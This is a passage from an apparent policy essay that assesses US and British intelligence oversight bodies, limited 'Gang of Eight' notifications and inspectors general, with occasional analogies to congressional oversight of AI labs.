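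The CIA's acting general counsel also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had previously been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and his name appeared in the study more than 1,600 times. Feinstein regarded the referral as a possible attempt to intimidate her staff. The inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation and traced it to inaccurate information from the two lawyers. The inspector general also noted that the acting general counsel had recused himself from matters concerning the programme and so knew little about the dispute.

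Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders in July (Dilanian, 2014, *CIA director apologizes for Senate computer searches*). But an internal board recommended no discipline for the five employees. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) pointed out that nobody had signed an agreement on access to the Senate's files, and that at each login staff clicked past a warning that they had no expectation of privacy. CIA technicians had searched the Senate's side of the network before, sometimes because Senate staff had asked them to find a document.

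This defence does more to explain how the search could happen than to excuse it. Both sides were in a hurry in 2009 and put off the hard questions. An overseer who works on a lab's computers would need a signed agreement on who may see the overseer's notes and searches. Otherwise the lab could learn what the overseer suspected and prepare its answers.

In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to release a summary, so at least three Republicans supported publication. It asked the president to declassify the text instead of using its own disclosure procedure. After eight months of argument over redactions, the summary of about 500 pages came out on 9 December 2014. The full study of more than 6,700 pages stayed secret. After Republicans won the Senate that autumn, the new chair, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study, and in 2017 several agencies did.

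The summary nevertheless helped change the law. Feinstein had warned that President Obama's ban on brutal interrogation was only an executive order, which a successor could cancel. In 2015 she and the Republican John McCain proposed writing the limits into statute. The Senate agreed by 78 votes to 21, and the limits became law that November.

The case is encouraging evidence that a committee can act independently of party, since a Democratic chair fought the CIA under a Democratic administration. But the oversight was slow. The committee started its review after the president had closed the programme, and the public saw the results twelve years after the first interrogations. An AI lab might train and replace several generations of systems in that time.

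### The House committee divides

Early in 2017 both committees began investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. The House chair was Devin Nunes, a Republican who had served on Donald Trump's transition team, and the senior Democrat was Adam Schiff. In March, Nunes viewed intelligence reports on the White House grounds. The next day, before showing the material to the committee's Democrats, he told journalists, and then the president, that agencies had incidentally collected communications of Trump's associates. He gave up leadership of the inquiry in April while the House Ethics Committee considered whether he had disclosed classified information. It cleared him in December.

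The House Republicans ended the inquiry in March 2018 and reported finding no evidence of collusion between Trump's campaign and Russia. They also disputed the agencies' judgment that Vladimir Putin had wanted Trump to win. The Democrats published a dissent and said the majority had refused to pursue important witnesses.

The Senate committee, which also had a Republican majority, endorsed the agencies' judgment. It worked until August 2020, when it approved its fifth and last volume by 14 votes to 1. In that volume, the committee identified one man as a Russian intelligence officer and described his contacts with Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, as a grave counterintelligence threat. The two committees had the same legal right to information and similar evidence, so the law cannot explain why the parties kept working together on only one of them. The nearly equal party numbers and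 joint leadership of the Senate committee probably helped, as did the personalities of Burr and the Democratic vice-chair, Mark Warner, though no rule can guarantee such personalities.

In January 2018 Nunes's staff wrote a four-page memo accusing the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Justice Department of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The committee's Republicans voted to publish it under the House disclosure rule, the first use of that procedure. At the same meeting they voted against publishing the Democrats' rebuttal. The FBI said publicly that it had grave concerns about omissions in the memo, but Trump declassified it on 2 February.

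The committee then voted unanimously to release the rebuttal. This time Trump objected on national-security grounds, and a redacted version appeared about three weeks after the Republican memo. Congress had created the disclosure procedure so that legislators could publish what a president wanted to hide, but its first use helped a president under investigation discredit the people investigating him.

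The memo had some basis. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found serious errors and omissions in the applications to watch Page. But the House committee had made it hard for anyone to tell a legitimate complaint from a partisan one, which is damaging for an overseer whose evidence the public cannot see.

Relations did not recover when control of the House changed. In March 2019, all nine Republicans on the committee called on Schiff, now its chair, to resign the post. In January 2023, the new Republican Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, refused to seat Schiff and another California Democrat, Eric Swalwell, on the committee. McCarthy accused Schiff of misusing the committee and lying about Russia. He objected to Swalwell because of past contact with a suspected Chinese agent, which Swalwell had ended after the FBI warned him. The FBI had not accused Swalwell of wrongdoing. McCarthy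 also pointed out that Democrats had removed two Republicans from other committees in 2021.

The Democrats' choice of members did not bind the Speaker, who makes the appointments to the House intelligence committee. A few days later, Republicans had to hold a vote of the whole House to remove Ilhan Omar from the Foreign Affairs Committee, because it is a standing committee.

In January 2025, five days before Trump returned to office, Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner had supported aid to Ukraine and the renewal of a major surveillance law. He told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Trump's Florida residence. Johnson denied that the decision was Trump's and said the committee needed a fresh start. Rick Crawford of Arkansas replaced Turner.

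We cannot be sure which account is right, because the public would have seen the same thing either way. A president-elect who wanted a different chair would have needed to persuade only one person.

### Patrols and alarms

The committees often do little even when their members get along, which party conflict does not explain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they inspect a sample of its work, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to find violations and complain, and act when someone complains.

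McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms to police patrols. Patrols spend time on activities that bother nobody and still miss most violations. With alarms, outsiders do much of the searching, and a legislator who responds to one gets credit from the people who care about the problem.

The fire-alarm argument depends on outsiders being able to tell when something has gone wrong. A farmer knows when an agriculture programme has treated him badly, but someone under secret surveillance usually doesn't know about it. The interrogation study began only because a journalist learned of the destroyed tapes. An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service described the committees' usual work as "desultory police patrolling", interrupted by bursts of energy after shocks such as the Iran-Contra scandal and the attacks of September 2001.

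In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Zegart supported her argument about electoral incentives by comparing intelligence with other policy fields. The Senate intelligence committee held fewer hearings than committees covering fields such as banking and the armed services, and its members had less time to become experts. Other committees hear from interest groups, which supply information, notice failures and reward helpful legislators at election time. Intelligence has few such groups, and members cannot tell voters what they read in classified files.

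Hearings are an imperfect measure because Congress and the agencies also have hundreds of briefings, written reports and calls each year, according to an essay in Just Security. The essay concludes that they have plenty of contact but too much of it concerns minor details. It suggests organizing the committees' staff by subject instead of by agency, so that a few people could become expert enough to assess AI projects across the government.

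An AI committee might be somewhat better placed than the intelligence committees, because companies, unions and safety organizations all lobby on AI and could alert Congress to harm from a released product. They could not do this for an unreleased system, so a committee that relied on others to report problems would depend heavily on the lab's employees and any outsiders the lab admitted.

### A committee with real power

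Congress once had a much stronger committee to oversee a secret technology, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. It had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme and civilian nuclear power. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees.

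The committee got much more out of the same words. It had sole jurisdiction over nuclear legislation and saw restricted data that other committees could not obtain. It employed about twenty people, while most committees were limited to ten, and it could also use the commission's personnel. From 1951, agencies had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before carrying them out, which gave it time to block them. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* cites a 1961 study that called the committee probably the most powerful congressional committee in the nation's history.

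Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971. He was also shocked by how closely the committee's staff worked with the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear-powered ships.

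Nearly all the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more nuclear power. They settled questions privately with the Atomic Energy Commission, and Congress usually received a single proposal that it had little knowledge to challenge. By the 1970s, people worried about reactor safety had nobody on the committee to turn to. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the following year.

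The joint committee had more insight and more power to act than the intelligence committees ever had. But it was too attached to the mission of the agency it watched, and no rule about appointments or removals would have fixed that. An AI committee made up of people who mainly wanted American labs to beat China's could have the same problem, even with equal numbers from each party. Including members of committees that deal with labour, consumer protection and civil liberties would give some protection. The joint committee's most aggressive power is also no longer available in its old form, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a law.

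### The British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. Its formal rules make it easier for the executive to control than the congressional committees. The prime minister nominates the members after consulting the leader of the opposition, although each house must approve them. Ministers can refuse to give the committee some information, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the intelligence services' work.

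Since 2013 the members of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee have elected their own chair. In July 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair, and his party had five of the nine seats. Another Conservative member, Julian Lewis, secretly agreed to stand with the opposition's support and won with their four votes and his own. The Conservatives expelled him from their parliamentary party the same day, but he remained chair because only a vote of the House of Commons could remove him from the committee.

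A week later the committee published a report on Russian interference in British politics that its predecessor had sent to Johnson the previous October. Johnson had not cleared it for publication before the general election in December 2019. He approved it after the election, but there was no new committee to publish it until the summer.

With a one-seat majority on the committee, Boris Johnson needed every member from his party to cooperate, and one did not. Secure seats and a chair elected by the members were enough to defeat him. The same two rules would have prevented a Speaker from unilaterally replacing Turner as chair of the House committee.

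The British committee is weaker at obtaining evidence. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers involved. In 2025 it complained publicly that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controlled its resources.

### The committees under the five tests

| Test | Senate committee | House committee | British committee |
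|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The Senate, following each party's leaders | The Speaker, for both parties | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees |
| Who can remove members? | The Senate; the majority leader cannot do it alone | The Speaker, alone | The house to which the member belongs |
| Where does its information come from? | Mostly the agencies, with a right to request documents and issue subpoenas | The same | The agencies, subject to a ministerial veto |
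| Who pays for it? | The Senate, with a protected share for the minority | The House | The government |
| Whom can it tell? | The public, unless the president objects and the Senate agrees | The public, unless the president objects and the House agrees | Parliament, after the prime minister has reviewed the text |

A president cannot take over either American committee directly. But in the House, a president who has the Speaker's loyalty can get an unwelcome chair or opponent removed without a vote. In the Senate, a president would have to win over senators one at a time, and would still face seven minority members who know the secrets. The Senate committee's considerable advantage comes from rules about seats, staff money and who may call a meeting.

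All the committees are weak on the third test. The CIA described its interrogation programme misleadingly for years, and the Senate committee discovered this only by reading the agency's own cables. An AI committee would likewise need staff who could read a lab's internal messages and test records, and preferably use the lab's AI system themselves.

Members can also raise an alarm alone by speaking in Congress, where the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from prosecution even if they reveal secrets. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. In December 2014 Senator Mark Udall, who had lost his bid for re-election the month before, described some of the Panetta review's conclusions on the Senate floor and called for Brennan to resign. The chamber can still punish a member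 who speaks out this way, and party leaders can take away committee seats.

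## The Gang of Eight

A president who limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight tells each party's leaders in the House and Senate and its senior members on the two intelligence committees, four people from each party. This equal split protects less against capture by one party than it appears to, because the eight rely on the executive branch for almost everything they hear. Before bombing Iran in June 2025, the Trump administration told the Republican leaders of both chambers, while the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees found out afterwards.

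### How limited notification works

In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Tehran, and the mission failed. He had not told the intelligence committees in advance because he feared a leak. Several members sympathized, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw Carter's silence as a sign of distrust. He suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress adopted a version of his idea later that year. The president could now tell fewer people, but was supposed to tell them before the operation began.

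Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the procedure now works like this:

1. The president signs a finding, which is a written decision that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or that would break American law.
2. The finding normally goes to both committees before the operation starts. If the president decides that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, it can go to the eight alone, plus any other congressional leaders the president chooses.
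3. The president must explain the restriction in writing. The chair of each committee receives a signed copy of the finding.
4. The other committee members learn that the eight have received a finding. They also get a general description of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.
5. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all committee members or give the eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law sets no limit on renewals.
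6. The president must report significant changes in the operation in writing, and keep a record of which legislators received the finding and when.

Congress added the notice to other members, the 180-day review and the record-keeping in 2010. The House committee had wanted the committees, not the president, to decide when to restrict a briefing. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the Senate's milder changes. The notice to other members is probably the most useful of them, since members who know a secret exists can at least ask about it. The 180-day review is weaker, because only the eight see the president's reasons for continuing the restriction.

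The law also provides for cases in which the president gives no advance notice. The president must then "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1991 congressional negotiators took "timely" to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that standard, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

Congress had reason to want a deadline for being told about covert operations. Ronald Reagan signed the finding authorizing secret missile transfers to Iran on 17 January 1986. A few months later, his CIA director reportedly agreed to tell the Senate intelligence committee before any continuing operation first supplied significant military equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The committee still did not hear about the missiles until the affair became public that November.

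An older, informal practice covers secret programmes other than covert actions, mainly those that collect intelligence. Agencies brief only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, who are known as the Gang of Four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, neither statute nor committee rules provide for these briefings, which are usually oral. The president therefore does not have to give written reasons for limiting a briefing or review the limit after 180 days. Some critics consider the practice unlawful, but committee leaders have generally accepted it.

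### What the eight can do

None of the eight can veto an operation, but they can object, and a president might hesitate to go ahead if the leaders of both parties objected. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House committee, had little patience with colleagues who called themselves powerless. He recalled complaining to President George W. Bush at least once and getting a policy changed.

The eight might also influence funding. The CIA generally pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve, which Congress refills each year. The eight could ask the committees not to refill it, but they would first have to tell the committees what the money was for.

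No statute clearly forbids the Gang of Eight to tell the full intelligence committees what they learn. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when the full committees should know, and expected the committees to write procedures for this. The committees' rules apparently never covered it. According to participants from Congress, the procedures that did develop came from the executive branch. In 2006 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to President Bush that members at these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a later chair, said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings either. A member could refuse these conditions, but might then hear less at the next briefing.

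### Stellar Wind

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant and to collect records of calls and emails in bulk. The programme was code-named Stellar Wind. Although it was surveillance and not covert action, the administration told only a few members of Congress, usually the leaders of the two intelligence committees.

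On 17 July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate committee, attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney and wrote to him by hand the same day. Rockefeller said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices so that he could later prove he had objected.

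Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the *New York Times* revealed the programme. He said the administration had never given the members it briefed a chance to approve or disapprove. The committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, accused him of feigning helplessness, arguing that a senator has many ways to pressure an administration.

Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have demanded a lawyer or refused further briefings until he got one. But he would still have needed the lawyer, and probably an engineer, to tell whether his worries were justified. A legislator who learned of an unreleased AI system in a short oral briefing would have much the same problem.

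The lack of shared records also led to disputes. In March 2004 the White House called in the eight after Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the consensus among the leaders was to continue. Several Democrats who attended denied this. Gonzales had written notes after the meeting, but the legislators mostly had to rely on memory.

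### The interrogation briefings

The CIA first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, a month after its interrogators had waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, who had been the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the CIA had told her that its lawyers considered waterboarding legal, but not that interrogators had used it. According to the CIA's records, the briefing covered techniques that its officers had used. Porter Goss, the committee's Republican chair, who attended with Pelosi, thought everyone present must have understood that the agency meant to use the techniques.

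The CIA's records were not reliable enough to settle the argument. They listed four briefings for Bob Graham, who then chaired the Senate committee. Graham, who habitually recorded his daily activities in pocket notebooks, checked them and found that three of the briefings had not taken place on the dates listed. The CIA conceded the point.

Harman, who replaced Pelosi on the House committee, learned in February 2003 that the CIA planned to destroy a videotape of Abu Zubaydah. She wrote to the agency's chief lawyer and urged it to reconsider, but the CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005. Her letter stayed secret until after the 2007 press report that set off the Senate's interrogation study. Harman had raised the problem almost five years before that report, but the CIA could safely ignore her objection because it was private.

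### Whom the administration told in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration briefed Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, according to Axios' *Trump administration briefed lawmakers before Israeli strikes* (2025). House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was still asking for a briefing after the attack.

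On 21 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Ferris and Rimmer reported for CNN, in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, that Johnson and Thune knew in advance. A little less than an hour before the strikes began, a caller told Schumer that military action was imminent but did not name the country. Officials tried several times to reach Jeffries but got through only after the attack. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also heard only afterwards. CNN first reported that Schumer was told afterwards too, but corrected its story when the White House objected.

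The White House described its calls as bipartisan courtesy, but Schumer could hardly have offered useful advice about an attack on a country nobody had named. Two days later, Jeffries complained that the eight had still not been briefed (Washington Examiner, *Hakeem Jeffries says 'Gang of Eight' has yet to be briefed*).

The administration told none of the eight before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials called members of Congress immediately afterwards. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he argued the operation required the right conditions on a particular night, so the administration could not tell people it might happen "at some point in the next 15 days". President Trump also cited Congress's "tendency to leak". Susan Collins, a Republican senator, thought the administration should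 have told Congress earlier.

A Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) asked why the administration had privately consulted oil companies, in the president's words, "before and after" the operation. Consulting the companies about Venezuela does not mean the administration told them the date of the raid, but Congress had good reason to ask what they knew.

The covert-action law probably did not require notice of either operation, because Trump himself announced both and the government was not trying to hide its role. Jacobson (2026), in the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes the legal scholar Michael Glennon, who thinks the Venezuela raid could not fit the law's definition of covert action. Briefing the eight before a major military operation is mostly a custom.

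Other laws apply to military action. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but courts have given little guidance on it. The Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after a military operation to capture a particular person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The administration called the Venezuela operation law enforcement with military support. An administration's choice of legal category can therefore affect which legislators hear about an operation and when.

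The administration gave more notice before the next attack on Iran. Rubio and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, briefed the eight on 24 February 2026. Rubio then called them on the evening of 27 February, hours before the strikes, and reached seven. Himes reportedly did not pick up (Washington Examiner, *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*, 2026).

| | Iran, June 2025 | Venezuela, January 2026 | Iran, February 2026 |
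|---|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders (Johnson and Thune) | Before | After | Before |
| Democratic leaders (Schumer and Jeffries) | Schumer shortly before, without the country's name; Jeffries after | After | Before |
| Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees (Warner and Himes) | After | After | Both at the earlier briefing; Himes reportedly missed the final call |

In February, all eight may have received notice of an attack without learning the most important fact, that the administration was considering regime change. According to a *New York Times* report summarized by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Rubio discussed the intelligence and possible timing but did not mention regime change.

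Johnson and Warner attended the same briefing on 2 March but disagreed afterwards about whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, according to Jewish Insider (2026). Warner told reporters that day that Congress had been "totally" irrelevant because it had not used its power, NOTUS reported.

### Does Congress leak more than the executive?

The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 is the best case for trusting the eight. Scripps News reports that the Obama administration briefed members of the group on events leading up to the raid, and the secret did not leak. American officials had been watching the compound in Pakistan since the previous summer. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later complained that officials in the White House Situation Room had agreed not to disclose operational details, and that the agreement was broken the next day.

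The Venezuela raid is a different kind of evidence, because the administration kept Congress out. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* learned of the raid shortly before it began and delayed publishing to protect the troops. The *Times*'s editor, Joseph Kahn, denied that his paper had verified details or held back a story at the administration's request. He acknowledged that its reporters had heard about preparations for bolder action, according to TheWrap's *NY Times Didn't Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin's Request*.

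Federal prosecutors later charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information about the raid's timing to make more than $400,000 on a betting site. The charges described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* are allegations, but if either the leak to the newspapers or the bets happened as described, Congress was almost certainly not the source.

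Presidents also disclose secrets themselves. In December 2025, Trump twice publicly mentioned a strike in Venezuela before the *New York Times* (2025) reported that the CIA had carried it out with a drone. Stellar Wind also became public through the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had contacted the *Times* about it.

Members of Congress do sometimes leak. Patrick Leahy, a former vice-chair of the Senate committee, admitted in 1987 that he had let a reporter see a draft of the committee's unclassified report on Iran-Contra, and he had left the committee over the leak.

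These cases undermine the claim that excluding Congress keeps an operation secret, but they don't show whether a typical legislator is more discreet than a typical official. Most secrets are known to far more officials than legislators, so we should expect more leaks from the executive even if both groups are equally careful. The public also never learns about most of the secrets that either group keeps.

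Telling eight people about a raid the day before probably adds little risk of a leak, about 0.02 per cent at the illustrative rate of 1 per cent per person per year used earlier. The true figure may be higher, because news of an imminent attack is more tempting to leak than most secrets. Rubio's argument about timing is better than Trump's about leaks, but the eight could have known about the plan without knowing which night it would happen. The bin Laden briefings suggest that they could have kept it secret.

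### Equal numbers, unequal information

Supporters of limited notification also argue that officials can speak more candidly to a small group. This argument has some merit, since an agency that expects a leak will share as little as possible. But the disputes over Stellar Wind and the interrogations both followed small, private briefings. If nobody in the audience can take notes or bring an expert, officials have less reason to be precise. Speed is a better argument for limited notification, as Rubio was able to telephone seven people in one evening.

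The Gang of Eight does well on the test of appointment because the president picks none of its members and neither party can gain a majority. The president also cannot remove members, although a Speaker friendly to the president can replace the House Intelligence Committee's chair, as happened to Mike Turner in 2025. Funding hardly matters, because the group has no budget or staff of its own.

The group's design does much less to ensure that its members receive equal and complete information. A president can inform allies first, give opponents less detail, or leave the same important fact out of everyone's briefing. Even the covert-action law guarantees a signed copy of the finding only to the two committee chairs. When the president's party controls both chambers, it receives both copies. Curlee (2026), in *After Good Faith*, notes that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so the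 chairs will change hands in January 2027. The right to the copies will then pass from Republicans to Democrats, although the eight will still be split evenly between the parties.

The last test is whom an overseer can tell, and the law gives the eight more freedom here than they have usually used. Bayh sometimes briefed his full committee on secrets that the executive had shared only with the committee's leaders. Rockefeller could have tried the same in 2003, when sixteen other senators on his committee were legally responsible for overseeing the National Security Agency and most of them did not know what it was doing.

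## Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can have the lawyers, technical experts and access to files that Rockefeller lacked, and they have written some of the most detailed accounts of abuse by American security agencies. But the president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed 17 in one day in January 2025.

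### How the office works

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put inspectors general in a dozen federal agencies, and Congress later extended the system to most of the government. In the large departments, the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. They can open many audits and investigations without the agency head's approval, read the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, but they cannot order the agency to change anything. According to *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the Texas Law Review, their influence comes mostly from publishing their findings, drawing the attention of Congress and the press, and referring suspected crimes to law enforcement.

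The CIA's inspector general has worked under a separate law since 1989. In 2010 Congress added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, because no existing inspector general could follow a problem from one agency into another. The new inspector general oversees programmes under the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies and offices. Twice a year the inspector general sends the director a report, and the director has 30 days to pass it to the intelligence committees with any comments.

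The intelligence community's inspector general has a legal right of "direct access" to all the information the job requires, however secret, but the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes substantive delays. The office lacks technical access to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so investigators have to ask other agencies for them. The people who handle these requests sometimes work for the person under investigation, or closely with them. An inspector at an AI lab would face the same obstacle if the team under investigation had to retrieve its own logs.

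Agency heads can also stop some inquiries. The CIA's director may halt one to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The defence secretary has a similar power when using it is "necessary to preserve the national security interests of the United States". The Daily Beast's *The Signalgate Scandal Could Still Get Much Worse for Pete Hegseth* reported that no recent defence secretary had used it. Having to explain the decision is probably a good deterrent, since Congress then learns what to investigate. Delaying documents is usually a more effective way for an agency head to obstruct an inquiry.

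### The "urgent concern" route

Intelligence employees cannot take secret evidence of wrongdoing to a journalist without risking prosecution. Congress therefore gave them a legal way to reach the intelligence committees through an inspector general. For a complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general, it works like this:

1. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency submits a complaint. It must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. A disagreement about policy does not count.
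2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general forwards it to the director of national intelligence, who must send it to the committees within seven calendar days.
4. If it does not, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the inspector general and then obtain and follow the director's instructions on doing so securely.

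The office forwards few complaints. It received seven between October 2025 and March 2026 and forwarded none. It decided that three did not raise an urgent concern and that two came from people not entitled to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. In one of the first three cases, new evidence arrived after the 14-day deadline. The inspector general could still investigate that complaint under other powers, but short deadlines evidently favour complainants who already have documents.

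### The Ukraine complaint

The best-known use of this route began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to help him win re-election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, took the full 14 days allowed for review. He found the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire.

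Maguire did not pass the complaint on within seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern because a president's diplomacy was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The news soon became public, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September.

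PBS News' *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* notes that the complaint helped start Trump's first impeachment, which ended in acquittal in February 2020. That April, Trump dismissed Atkinson. He gave Congress the 30 days' notice the law required but put Atkinson on leave immediately.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later attacked Atkinson's handling of the case in a press release, saying that he had relied on second-hand information and two biased witnesses (ODNI, 2026). The complainant had not heard the call between Trump and Zelensky. But Atkinson had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible, and the White House's own record of the call showed Trump asking for a "favor".

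The route worked in 2019 mainly because Atkinson told Congress that the executive branch was withholding something. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which closes the gap the Justice Department's lawyers found.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next serious test exposed a different gap in spring 2025, when an intelligence employee complained about the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes.

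The employee's lawyers gave a chronology in a letter published by Whistleblower Aid (2026), a group that represents government whistleblowers. The letter gives one side's account, but much of it quotes the inspector general. The employee finished submitting the complaint on 21 May 2025. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, she decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. Nobody told the employee about the second decision for almost eight months.

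Neither decision removed the employee's right to go to Congress. The employee asked for security instructions on 6 June, and the inspector general's office repeated the request to Gabbard's lawyers at least once a month, but no instructions came. Gabbard's general counsel later pointed out that the law sets no deadline for them.

Shortly before the employee completed the complaint, Gabbard had also placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office, where he still reported to her. Her press secretary said Kirk had found evidence that the office was politicized. Even if he had, a person who files a complaint against an official cannot feel reassured when an investigator reports to that official.

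The complaint reached Congress on 2 February 2026, when Christopher Fox, who had since become inspector general, delivered it by hand to the Gang of Eight. They could read a redacted copy but could not keep it or take notes. Fox said he would not have considered the complaint urgent but respected his predecessor's decision, according to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*. Republicans dismissed the allegations, and Democrats asked why the complaint had taken so long to arrive.

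Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said she had first seen it about two weeks earlier, and that it had stayed in a safe because the complainant had included very sensitive intelligence. The complainant's lawyers replied that the original one-page complaint left this material out, and that the inspector general's staff had asked for it afterwards.

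Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. In a letter, the two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees called this unprecedented, asked whether the president had claimed the privilege himself, and wrote that the complainant still had no security instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard resigned effective 30 June 2026, citing her husband's cancer (Associated Press, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director*, 2026). Trump then named Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director (Kurtzleben, *Trump appoints housing official as acting director of national intelligence*, 2026).

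The complaint may well have been weak, since neither inspector general endorsed it. But the law left the committees to judge that, and they could not do so without the underlying report. In both 2019 and 2025, a complaint about powerful people had to pass through an official who answered to the president, and the 2025 complaint was partly about that official. A better rule would let the inspector general arrange the meeting with the committees if the director gave no instructions within, say, seven days.

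### What inspectors general have found

In late 2002 and early 2003, the head of the CIA's clandestine operations told the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson, about its new interrogation programme and asked him to investigate reports of unauthorized methods. Other employees told Helgerson's office that they were worried about human rights violations. He finished his review in May 2004.

Helgerson found that CIA officers had threatened one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and had waterboarded another, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 183 times. The waterboarding differed from the procedure Justice Department lawyers had approved. Helgerson accepted that the programme as a whole had produced useful intelligence, but found it much harder to say whether the harshest methods had.

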